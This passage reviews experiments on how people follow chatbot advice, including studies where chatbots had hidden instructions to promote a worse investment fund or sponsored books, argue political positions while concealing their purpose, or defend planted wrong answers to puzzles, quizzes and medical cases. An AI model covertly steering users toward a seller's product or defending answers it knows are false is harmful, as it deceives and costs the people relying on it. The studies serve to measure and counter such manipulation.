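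The popularity of B also inflated the rate at which people followed one of the chatbots' two possible errors. When a chatbot wrongly promoted B to small investors, more than 80% chose it, but 72% would have done so anyway. Wrongly promoting A to large investors did far more damage, even though fewer followed the advice. About 52% of them chose A, compared with 12% of those without advice.

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* describes an experiment that had the same problem. Participants divided a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash after seeing a sound or unsound suggestion from a human, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. At first, the unsound suggestion included 20% cash, about what people tended to hold anyway, so they appeared to follow it more closely than the sound one. The researchers then collected more data with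 a different suggestion and added a group that received no advice. They found no material difference in how closely people followed the human and the AI.

### Why disclosing the bank's interest did not help

Investors were not measurably more sceptical of a chatbot from a bank that could profit from their choice, contrary to what Greubel and colleagues expected. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one under the bank's name and 34.4% under the neutral presentation. When it promoted the better fund, 90.0% and 87.2% chose it. Neither difference was significant, but the results are still compatible with the disclosure having reduced errors by up to about 9 percentage points.

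In the disclosure, investors read only that the participant representing the bank would receive a bonus whose size depended on the investor's choice of provider. They did not learn which provider paid the bonus, how large it was, or that the chatbot had instructions to promote one provider regardless of the facts. Investors could have guessed that the bank preferred the provider its chatbot recommended, but the bank might also have earned a bonus from a good recommendation.

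Being more specific about which product benefits the seller may not be enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and let people choose a book to keep. When a chatbot had instructions to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one. Among others who received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, 55.5% chose one, which was not a significant difference. The sponsored books were no worse than the rest, so participants had less reason to resist than the investors did.

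Fuller disclosure worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure and by 13.1 points when a label identified the chatbot as an AI, which nearly everyone had recognised anyway. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose.

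The contrast suggests that people need to know that an adviser will argue for a position regardless of its merits, not just that somebody may profit. This is a conjecture, because the experiments differed in many ways besides the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cannot say which part of the text caused the difference.

More sceptical investors would not necessarily be better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If a disclosure halved investors' general readiness to follow the chatbot and changed nothing else, they would follow about 50% of its wrong recommendations instead of 65%, but also only 79% of its right ones instead of 89%. Greubel and colleagues propose a safeguard that avoids this trade-off. It automatically checks whether an equivalent product would leave the client better off in every case, which takes one line of arithmetic for these two funds.

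### What the transcripts explain

The chatbots got investors to choose the promoted fund in about 78% of conversations, and human advisers did so in about 68%. Greubel and colleagues looked for the reason in the transcripts of all 2,000 conversations. They combined lay and professional advisers, so most of the human advisers in this analysis were lay people.

Investors sent about as many messages to chatbots as to people. Both kinds of adviser usually gave a clear recommendation and discussed fees, although chatbots discussed fees more often (91% against 81%). Some human advisers made irrelevant arguments, such as citing the fund's performance, which was identical for both providers before fees. The chatbots' lead was almost unchanged, at 9.5 points, after accounting for the types of argument used.

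Style did not explain the chatbots' lead either. Their language was more analytical, while human advisers wrote in a more positive and confident tone, which was associated with greater success. Adjusting for these and other features of language slightly widened the gap. The chatbots tended to write more than people, but length was not clearly associated with success overall. Answers were limited to three short sentences, so the chatbots are very unlikely to have won by overwhelming investors with information, which is how Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of the AI advantage in their experiments.

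Greubel and colleagues then asked GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each adviser was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. Chatbots averaged 6.2 and people 4.7. In the conversations with usable language measures, adjusting for this rating reduced the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2, but the gap was 6.3 points when the analysis also included those measures. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice and might favour its own style, but ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave similar results.

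The raters saw only the text, so their ratings show that the difference is visible there. The ratings do not show what makes the text persuasive. How much the source label contributed is also unknown, because investors who received a chatbot's text knew that it came from a chatbot.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested the effects of wording and source label separately in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote the same financial advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum, then showed 285 Americans the advice with a correct source label, a wrong one or none. Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including willingness to rely on the advice. Most of this advantage remained when the advice had no label. Participants also rated the AI-style advice as better overall,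 and better suited to the situation, when it was labelled as coming from a human.

Neither the style nor the label would therefore be expected to give a chatbot the lead it had in Bayreuth. But Kapadia and colleagues wrote the texts themselves and collected ratings, not choices, and the two can differ in financial advice. Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found such a difference in three experiments with 1,176 participants whose pay depended on their investments. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's, but most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser.

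## Planted chatbot errors without a human comparison

Some experimenters plant errors in a chatbot's advice but don't compare it with advice from a human. If they randomly choose which advice is wrong, they can measure how often people follow the chatbot's right and wrong answers, and therefore how well people tell them apart. If some participants work without advice, the experimenters can also measure how much the errors lower accuracy.

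This design cannot show algorithm appreciation, because participants might have adopted as many of the same errors, or more, from a human expert. Comparing the results with the adoption rate for human advice in another experiment does not solve the problem, since the questions and participants differ.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

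For each question, participants could open a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. In the first study, 238 people in a university laboratory had access to the chatbot and 121 did not.

Participants with access opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The equivalent rates from all three of Shaw and Nave's studies are below, with d′ and the criterion calculated from them. Participants did not answer before consulting the chatbot, so the rates include cases where they already agreed with it.

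| Study and condition | Right answer followed | Wrong answer followed | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: laboratory | 93% | 80% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| 2: no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 67% | 72% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Participants who consulted the chatbot were poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, except when they received a bonus and feedback. With 30 seconds per question, they followed slightly more of the wrong answers than of the right ones, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how selective they were.

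### Who opened the chat

The 79.8% covers only the times participants chose to consult the chatbot. People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. The figure therefore gives extra weight to trusting participants, because people count more the more often they opened the chat. If Shaw and Nave had shown everyone the chatbot's answers, the rate at which people followed wrong ones would probably have been lower.

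Participants in the first study do not seem to have consulted the chatbot mainly when they were stuck, which would have left them with no answer of their own to compare with its advice. The published rates imply that when the chatbot was set to give the right answer but participants left the chat closed, they answered about 45% of the questions correctly. People without access to the chatbot did about as well, with 45.8% correct.

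Self-selection does not bias the comparison between right and wrong advice in the same way. Participants could not know before opening the chat which kind they would get, and they opened it almost equally often in both cases (54.4% and 52.8%). The difference between 92.7% and 79.8% is therefore a fair measure of how well the people who consulted the chatbot could tell good advice from bad, though it may not apply to people who prefer to work alone.

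### What the errors cost

Shaw and Nave measured the effect on accuracy across all questions, whether or not the participant had opened the chat. Participants answered 45.8% correctly without access to the chatbot, 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The errors therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, far less than one might expect from a following rate of 80%.

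One reason is that participants answered nearly half of the questions without opening the chat. If having the chatbot available made no difference to those answers, the whole loss came from the other 53% of questions, where it would have been about 27 points. This assumption is plausible because people in the second study who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people do without one.

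Participants adopted 80% of the wrong answers after opening the chat, and the loss of 27 points is only a third of that. Most of the other adopted answers would probably have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot's error was the one people tend to make on these puzzles. A participant who had already thought of 10 cents for the ball would have seen the same answer from the chatbot.

This makes it harder to interpret what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They count every adopted error as surrender and every correct answer given against the chatbot's advice as "cognitive offloading", the deliberate use of a tool while one's own reasoning stays active. By this count, people surrendered in 73% of the cases where they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But the final answer does not show how much someone thought. A person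 who works through the puzzle, makes the usual mistake and then sees the chatbot make it too is counted as having surrendered, even though she reasoned for herself.

Asking people for an answer before they open the chat would separate the two cases. It might also make them think harder and so reduce the behavior Shaw and Nave wanted to observe.

The chatbot also raised accuracy more when it was right than it lowered it when it was wrong. At the rates in the first study, access to it would raise overall accuracy if it was right on more than about 36% of the questions. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not necessarily irrational, because it can make sense to defer to a system that usually does better. Their participants could not have known that hidden instructions had made this chatbot much less reliable than usual.

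### Confidence, bonuses and feedback

After the puzzles, participants in the first study rated their overall confidence in their answers. Those with the chatbot averaged 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. The chatbot group's accuracy was only about 5 points higher, at roughly 51%, so access to the chatbot made participants more overconfident. Those who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

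The third study, with 450 people recruited online, measured confidence after every question. Participants were more confident on questions where they could use the chatbot than on the one question where they couldn't (82% against 78%). They were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to give right or wrong answers.

Some of these participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80% in the group without bonuses or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers. So they became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to take advice, as a general warning might have made them. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so their study cannot separate the effects of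 the two.

Wrong advice still lowered accuracy among participants with bonuses and feedback. They answered 45.5% of the questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, against 30.7% in the other group, but they also did much better on the question without a chatbot, scoring 64.2% against 42.4%. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points with bonuses and feedback and about 12 without. The difference between these losses could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that bonuses and feedback made the loss smaller. They seem to have made people better at the puzzles generally, but the chatbot's errors still undid much of that improvement.

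### Physicians with training in AI

People who follow a chatbot on a trick question might be more careful in their own profession. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

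The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, along with their usual reference sources. The 22 physicians in the control group received the recommendations unmodified. For the other 22, Qazi and colleagues planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

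The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and their proposed next steps. Three physicians graded the responses without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
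| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the 95% confidence interval for the reasoning score runs from 8 to 20 points. The errors may have lowered scores in the cases that contained them by more than these averages suggest, because the averages appear to cover all six cases, three of which came with sound advice in both groups. If performance on those three was unaffected, the reasoning score on the other three fell by roughly 23 to 28 points.

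These results show that physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Every participant had received the training, so the results can't establish whether it helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard.

### Why the control group is not a baseline

Both groups of physicians received advice, so the 14-point difference combines two effects. A planted error can mislead a physician who would have made the right diagnosis on her own. It can also replace the correct advice that another physician needed because she would have missed the diagnosis on her own. The second physician does worse than she would have in the control group, but no worse than she would have without a chatbot.

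Nobody in the trial worked without advice, so how physicians would have scored on their own is unknown. If they would have scored 85%, the good advice was useless and the errors account for the whole drop. If they would have scored 60%, even the advice with errors in half of the cases left them better off overall.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan that did include a group with only conventional resources. The 58 physicians, who had also received training in AI, completed cases of the same kind. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4% and those who could not scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points.

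If GPT-4o's unmodified advice raised the scores of Qazi's control group by the same amount, the group would have scored about 57% without it. The other group seems to have scored close to that on the three cases with planted errors. By this estimate, the errors mostly cancelled the benefit of having a language model and did little further harm.

But this is only an illustration. Physicians with a language model scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in the later one, so the later trial may have had easier cases or better advice. Physicians in the earlier trial also had access to the model itself, while Qazi and colleagues offered recommendations they had prepared in advance.

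The missing human baseline matters less when a hospital is assessing errors in a system it already uses, since the relevant alternative is the same system without the errors. It matters more when the hospital is deciding whether to introduce the system. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether a senior colleague's mistaken diagnosis would have misled these physicians as often. Gaube's experiment with chest X-rays is more informative on that point because physicians received identical advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human.

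### Checking a warm or a neutral chatbot

Shaw and Nave asked their online participants not to use outside help. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people look answers up, as anyone who doubts a chatbot can at home. The participants answered six multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, such as which animals other than primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror.

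A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 automatically showed an answer beside each question. Three of the six answers were wrong. For example, the wrong answer to the mirror question was Asian elephants, and the right one was bottlenose dolphins. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, click a button for a Google search or consult any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

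The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, while others used one that gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional language, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue the conversation.

Participants differed sharply in how much they checked the chatbot's answers. For each of the six questions, 82 participants visited at least one website that was not an AI tool, while 63 never visited one. Whether an answer was right made no measurable difference to whether participants checked it, which is understandable because they had little way to tell beforehand which answers were wrong.

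Participants who checked websites tended to trust chatbots less, and checking was more common for questions that participants thought were hard for the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing attitudes drive the decision to verify. However, they measured trust at the end of the experiment and perceived difficulty after each answer. Participants who looked up an answer and found that the chatbot was wrong may have trusted it less afterward, and may have decided only then that the question was hard for it. The wide differences in how often people checked are more reliable evidence that checking is partly a habit, because the browser extension recorded checking directly.

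### Why looking things up did not help much

Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The way Yazan and colleagues chose the errors helps explain this. They looked for questions on which sources conflict, and usually gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. For example, someone who checked the claim that Venezuela has the most plant species in South America after Brazil could find a Wikipedia list that supported it, although more recent figures favor Colombia.

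Such errors are realistic, because conflicting sources also mislead chatbots that search the web. They are unusually hard to detect by checking, so the experiment probably understates how much a quick search would help against an error that a chatbot had invented. One or two of the "wrong" answers are debatable. Participants did worst on the question of when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Yazan and colleagues count 2009 as the correct answer, but Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000.

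Participants who generally consulted more AI tools were more accurate than other participants, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking one AI's answers with another. But the same participant was no more accurate on the questions for which she consulted more tools. The advantage may therefore come from differences between participants rather than from the additional checks.

### Agreement with the warm chatbot

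When the chatbot was warm, the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high (p = .030), and the odds that they agreed with a right answer were nearly twice as high (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first result because the second was not statistically significant, although it came close. Converting the regression coefficients into approximate following rates for a typical participant makes the similarity between the two effects clearer.

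| Chatbot | Right answer followed | Wrong answer followed | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 75% | 35% | 1.05 |
| Warm | 85% | 53% | 0.98 |

Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, while barely changing how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between chatbots and lay advisers in the quiz and investment experiments was similar.

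Warmth did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, even though they agreed with the warm chatbot's errors more often. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy.

There was no sign that warmth made people check less. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them found it off-putting. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth works subconsciously, but people may instead have noticed the tone and not thought it worth mentioning.

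### Comparing the following rates

Participants followed 80% of the wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's first study and perhaps 35% to 53% in Yazan's experiment. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that being able to search the web halves the adoption of errors. Shaw and Nave's figure includes only people who had chosen to open the chat, while Yazan and colleagues showed the chatbot's answer to everyone. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot and adopted its error on 42% of all the questions where it was set to be wrong.

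The errors also differed in how tempting they were. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the answer that people tend to think of first, whereas presumably few of Yazan's participants had strong views about mirrors and elephants. The physicians could check GPT-4o's advice against their professional knowledge, but the trial's main results are scores, which do not measure how many physicians adopted the planted diagnosis.

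The share of wrong advice is less of an obstacle, since in all three experiments, participants who received planted errors got wrong advice about half the time.

Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who agreed with all six of the chatbot's answers and finished in under five minutes. This was a sensible way to remove people who were clicking through for the money, but it may also have removed some who trusted the chatbot and saw no need to check. Most people left the study when they learned they had to install the browser extension. Because of both losses, the rate at which participants followed the chatbot is a poor guide to how the public behaves.

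Only Shaw and Nave included people who worked without advice, so only their experiments show how much the errors reduced accuracy compared with having no chatbot. Yazan's study had no such group, so it can't show how many participants would have chosen the elephants anyway.

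## Whether people notice wrong advice and learn from it

People who receive wrong advice may notice a problem, reject the answer, challenge the adviser, or trust the adviser less next time. One response doesn't guarantee the others. A person can suspect an answer is wrong and still adopt it, or reject it without telling the adviser why and then believe the same adviser about the next question. A following rate measures only whether people reject the answer. Jones and colleagues have evidence on all four responses from the three experiments they ran before comparing GPT-5 with human advisers.

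### After four wrong answers

In the first experiment of one study, 123 students learned the correct answer after each of five conversations with GPT-4.5. They had answered the first four questions very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly, but their confidence on the fifth averaged only 21%. In the fifth conversation, the model was right about half the time, regardless of its track record.

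The students learned from the feedback. A model that had been right in the first four conversations persuaded them in the fifth 95% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that had been wrong in all four. But 61% was still higher than the roughly 40% expected by chance.

That may be reasonable. Suppose a student expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it answer nine out of ten questions correctly. After four more errors, she has in effect seen nine right answers out of 14, so she should expect it to be right 64% of the time. A confidence of 21% on a question with two options means she thinks her own answer has about a 60% chance of being right. When she and the chatbot disagree, the chatbot is still slightly more likely to be right. A student with a weaker initial belief in chatbots should have stopped following this one.

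In the second experiment, the 128 students did not learn the correct answers, and a model that gave four wrong answers won 89% of the time, almost as often as a model that was always right (90%).

Still, the students noticed some of the errors. When the model disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted 83% of the always-right model's answers but only 53% of the always-wrong model's. Afterwards, they rated how often the model had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0 for the always-wrong model and 3.0 for the always-right one. But noticing errors and rejecting many wrong answers did not make them less willing to follow the model's next piece of advice.

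Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Students also had little alternative on the last question. A student who has almost no idea of the answer may follow an adviser she distrusts because guessing seems no better.

### Confident students and one-line hints

The third experiment ruled out this explanation. The last question for each of the 420 students was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned who received feedback. Some students had conversations with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint that named the supposedly correct answer and gave no reasons. The table shows how often students adopted the wrong answer to the last question.

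| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong model was no less persuasive in conversation than the always-right one. Its rate was slightly higher, at 48% versus 38%, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .351). Only about 3% of students would have switched without persuasion, so the model talked many of them out of an answer they had been almost certain of.

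Feedback reduced students' adoption of the final error from 48% to 21% when the model had always been wrong before that, but increased it from 38% to 67% when the model had always been right. By a rough calculation, that increase is about three standard errors. It doesn't fit well with Jones and colleagues' general conclusion that trust in these models starts high and people lose it rather than gain it.

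Students learned about hints much as they learned about conversations. An adviser's good record made both more successful, and it did not help conversations significantly more than hints (p = .566). Students may have treated the adviser's recommendation as a cue that had proved reliable or unreliable, without forming much of a relationship with the adviser.

Conversation helped students tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first four exchanges without feedback, students who disagreed with the model adopted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones after a conversation. With hints, they adopted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.9 for conversations and slightly below zero for hints. Arguments therefore gave students something to judge, but also made them readier to switch, so they adopted more wrong answers from conversations than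 from hints.

### Who resists a wrong answer

People mainly resist falsehoods when they feel sure of the truth. Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations, from all four experiments, in which a model disagreed with the participant. The truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident.

The difference came almost entirely from participants who had started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's success rate with them fell from 82% to 60%. Among those who had started with a wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Stubbornness alone therefore doesn't explain why confident participants were harder to persuade. Those who were right may have known more about the question than those who were wrong, which helped them resist a bad argument.

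This protection is limited because people are rarely both confident and right. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues chose questions that mislead intuition, so confident people are probably right more often on ordinary questions. But people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the truth advantage almost disappears in those cases.

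Knowing the subject did not seem to make students harder to persuade either. Those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions in those fields correctly, but the model persuaded them just as often. Students who said they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. The model's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the trait.

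### Questions and objections

Across the four experiments, participants asked the adviser probing questions in half of the conversations but explicitly disagreed in only 31%. The adviser took the opposite side from the participant in about three fifths of the conversations. Even if all the explicit disagreement occurred in those conversations, participants did not explicitly object in nearly half of them. The rate at which participants followed advice doesn't show whether they objected, because a participant who politely thanks the adviser and keeps her own answer counts the same as one who argues.

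Objecting to wrong advice can lead a chatbot to concede. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 was defending a wrong answer, it conceded in 11% of conversations where the participant had initially disagreed and 2.6% of those where they had agreed. The models won 8% of disagreements when they conceded and 71% when they did not. But most of the concessions involved a few answers that were hard to defend, and GPT-5 never conceded, so objecting may be less effective with newer models.

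### Mistake or deceit

People can notice that an adviser is often wrong without knowing why. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors and, separately, that the adviser had instructions to mislead. The always-wrong model averaged 5.7 for error and 5.9 for deceit, while the always-right model averaged 4.3 and 4.2. Both ratings rose with the number of errors, and students did not favour either explanation.

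The two questions were not alternatives, so students could believe both explanations. The consent form had also mentioned deception, which may have made them suspicious of every adviser. Still, the students saw a model get all four questions wrong, when guessing would produce two errors, and were not convinced that it was working against them. This matters because someone who suspects an honest error may ask the adviser to check its reasoning, which is no protection if the adviser has instructions to defend the error.

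Students had even more trouble identifying the cause when they got no feedback. In the second experiment, they thought the always-wrong model was less likely to have made errors than the model that was right half the time (4.1 versus 4.9). An adviser that consistently contradicts what people know may seem more credible than one that does so only some of the time, which may seem confused.

### Learning about human advisers

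Earlier researchers had found that people can learn which human advisers are reliable without seeing the right answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people when historical events happened and gave them advice consisting of a year and a range. As Jones and colleagues explain, such advice gives several clues to its quality. For the signing of the US Constitution, in 1787, a range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser is unsure, and a guess of 1450 shows that she knows little history. A guess of 1778 may be close enough to what the participant half remembers to make the adviser seem competent.

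An answer of "up" or "down" contains no such clues. All wrong guesses about the canoe are equally far from the truth, and the adviser can add an explanation that makes a wrong guess sound reasonable.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that, without feedback, participants also came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a useful clue as long as people are usually right, because an adviser who shares their answers is then usually right too. Jones and colleagues deliberately made agreement useless as a clue to the model's accuracy. Their students were wrong on two of the first four questions, and the model agreed with them on two.

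The difference between these studies and the one with the always-wrong chatbot therefore does not show that people learn more readily about human advisers than about chatbots. The earlier advisers gave numbers or simple choices, while the chatbot gave arguments. When Jones and colleagues put human advisers into the same kind of conversation, all participants received feedback, and a good track record then helped the model but not the human advisers. No participant in these experiments talked to a human expert without receiving feedback. It would be useful to know whether four fluent but wrong explanations would harm a physicist's credibility as little as they harmed GPT-4.5's.

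### Errors that people see and errors that they miss

The best-known result on algorithms seems to show the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their earnings to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

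This is compatible with the chatbot keeping its reputation in the second experiment, because only Dietvorst's participants saw the outcomes. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the registered plan for an experiment on programming advice, cites work in which algorithm aversion appeared only after participants received feedback about bad advice. The same person could therefore give up on a chatbot after one obvious mistake but keep adopting errors she never discovers.

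The students did not abandon GPT-4.5 altogether, even when its errors were visible. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, who could choose another forecaster, the students could only accept the model's answer or fall back on their own. They also heard a new argument each time, and it is probably harder to resist an adviser who is already explaining why you are wrong than to decline to use one in the first place.

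People can sometimes notice on their own when an AI's advice gets worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 participants classify 216 images with the help of a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally 90% again.

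Participants could compare the advice with the images. They noticed the errors, and their stated trust in the AI fell during the bad phase. Trust did not clearly change when accuracy fell to 75%, but it was lower once accuracy had dropped further, and it did not recover when the advice improved. Their behavior did recover, which was sensible because the advice was better by then. They benefited from the advice as much after the bad phase as before it, and reported using it about as much as at the start.

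### Warnings, disclaimers and explanations

A warning may help people detect wrong advice, or it may only make them less willing to follow any advice. The most informative experiments therefore report both how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

Peters and Scharlau told some participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They also told them that some of its errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition could help them spot the rest. The comparison group read that the AI was very good, though not perfect, and that they should use it.

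Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used 400 participants to test three aids for judging chatbot advice. One part of the experiment used difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. Another group's advice highlighted the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. A third group read an argument that didn't name the answer it supported, so they had to work it out.

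In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict based on the photographs and technical details together and was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also read an explanation, and some saw two further verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the technical details alone.

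The table shows how often people followed advice without and with each aid, and the d′ calculated from those rates. Bo's rates cover only cases where the participant and the AI disagreed at first, while the others also include cases where people agreed without needing to be persuaded.

| Aid | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to be sceptical | 85.9% → 85.1% | 46.0% → 44.2% | 1.18 → 1.19 |
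| Disclaimer | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 0.26 → 0.70 |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | 0.26 → 0.36 |
| Answer left implicit | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | 0.26 → 0.53 |
| Explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 0.27 → 0.35 |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | 0.31 → 0.30 |

The instruction to be sceptical had almost no effect. In a more detailed analysis, Peters and Scharlau compared participants' answers with their own earlier, unaided ones. Participants told to be sceptical gained slightly less from right advice and perhaps lost a little less from wrong advice. They may have stopped thinking about the instruction, which they received only once, before more than 200 images, whereas Bo and colleagues showed their disclaimer with every piece of advice.

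That disclaimer is the only aid in the table with which people followed significantly less wrong advice relative to right advice. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had not just become more reluctant to take advice. The evidence is still weak. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate for wrong advice, and made twelve comparisons of this ratio across all the aids and both tasks. Only the one for the disclaimer on the LSAT questions was significant (p = .04), and one such result in twelve could easily arise by chance. The gain in d′ is also only about one and a half times its standard error.

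Their ratio is also a flawed measure of detection, because it can rise when people become more reluctant to follow any advice. For the invented advisers A and B, which participants could judge equally well, the ratio would be 1.5 for A (90% against 60%) and 2.3 for B (70% against 30%). Highlighting raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.35 in a similar way, by making people follow less advice, both wrong and right. The marked words may not have been much of a guide to errors either, because a model's uncertainty about which word to use need not reflect whether its argument is sound.

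In the other task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio. Leaving out the final number, so that participants had to finish the calculation, cut the share who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. Participants were still about as poor at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. Many may have ignored the advice because they did not think it was worth finishing the calculation.

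### Reasons that make advice more persuasive

The used-car experiment gives little evidence that explanations help people find errors, even though a bad reason can reveal a bad answer. People who read an explanation followed significantly more of the right advice, but the share of wrong advice they overrode did not differ significantly. Mishra and colleagues point out that the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The small rise in d′ is well within what chance would produce.

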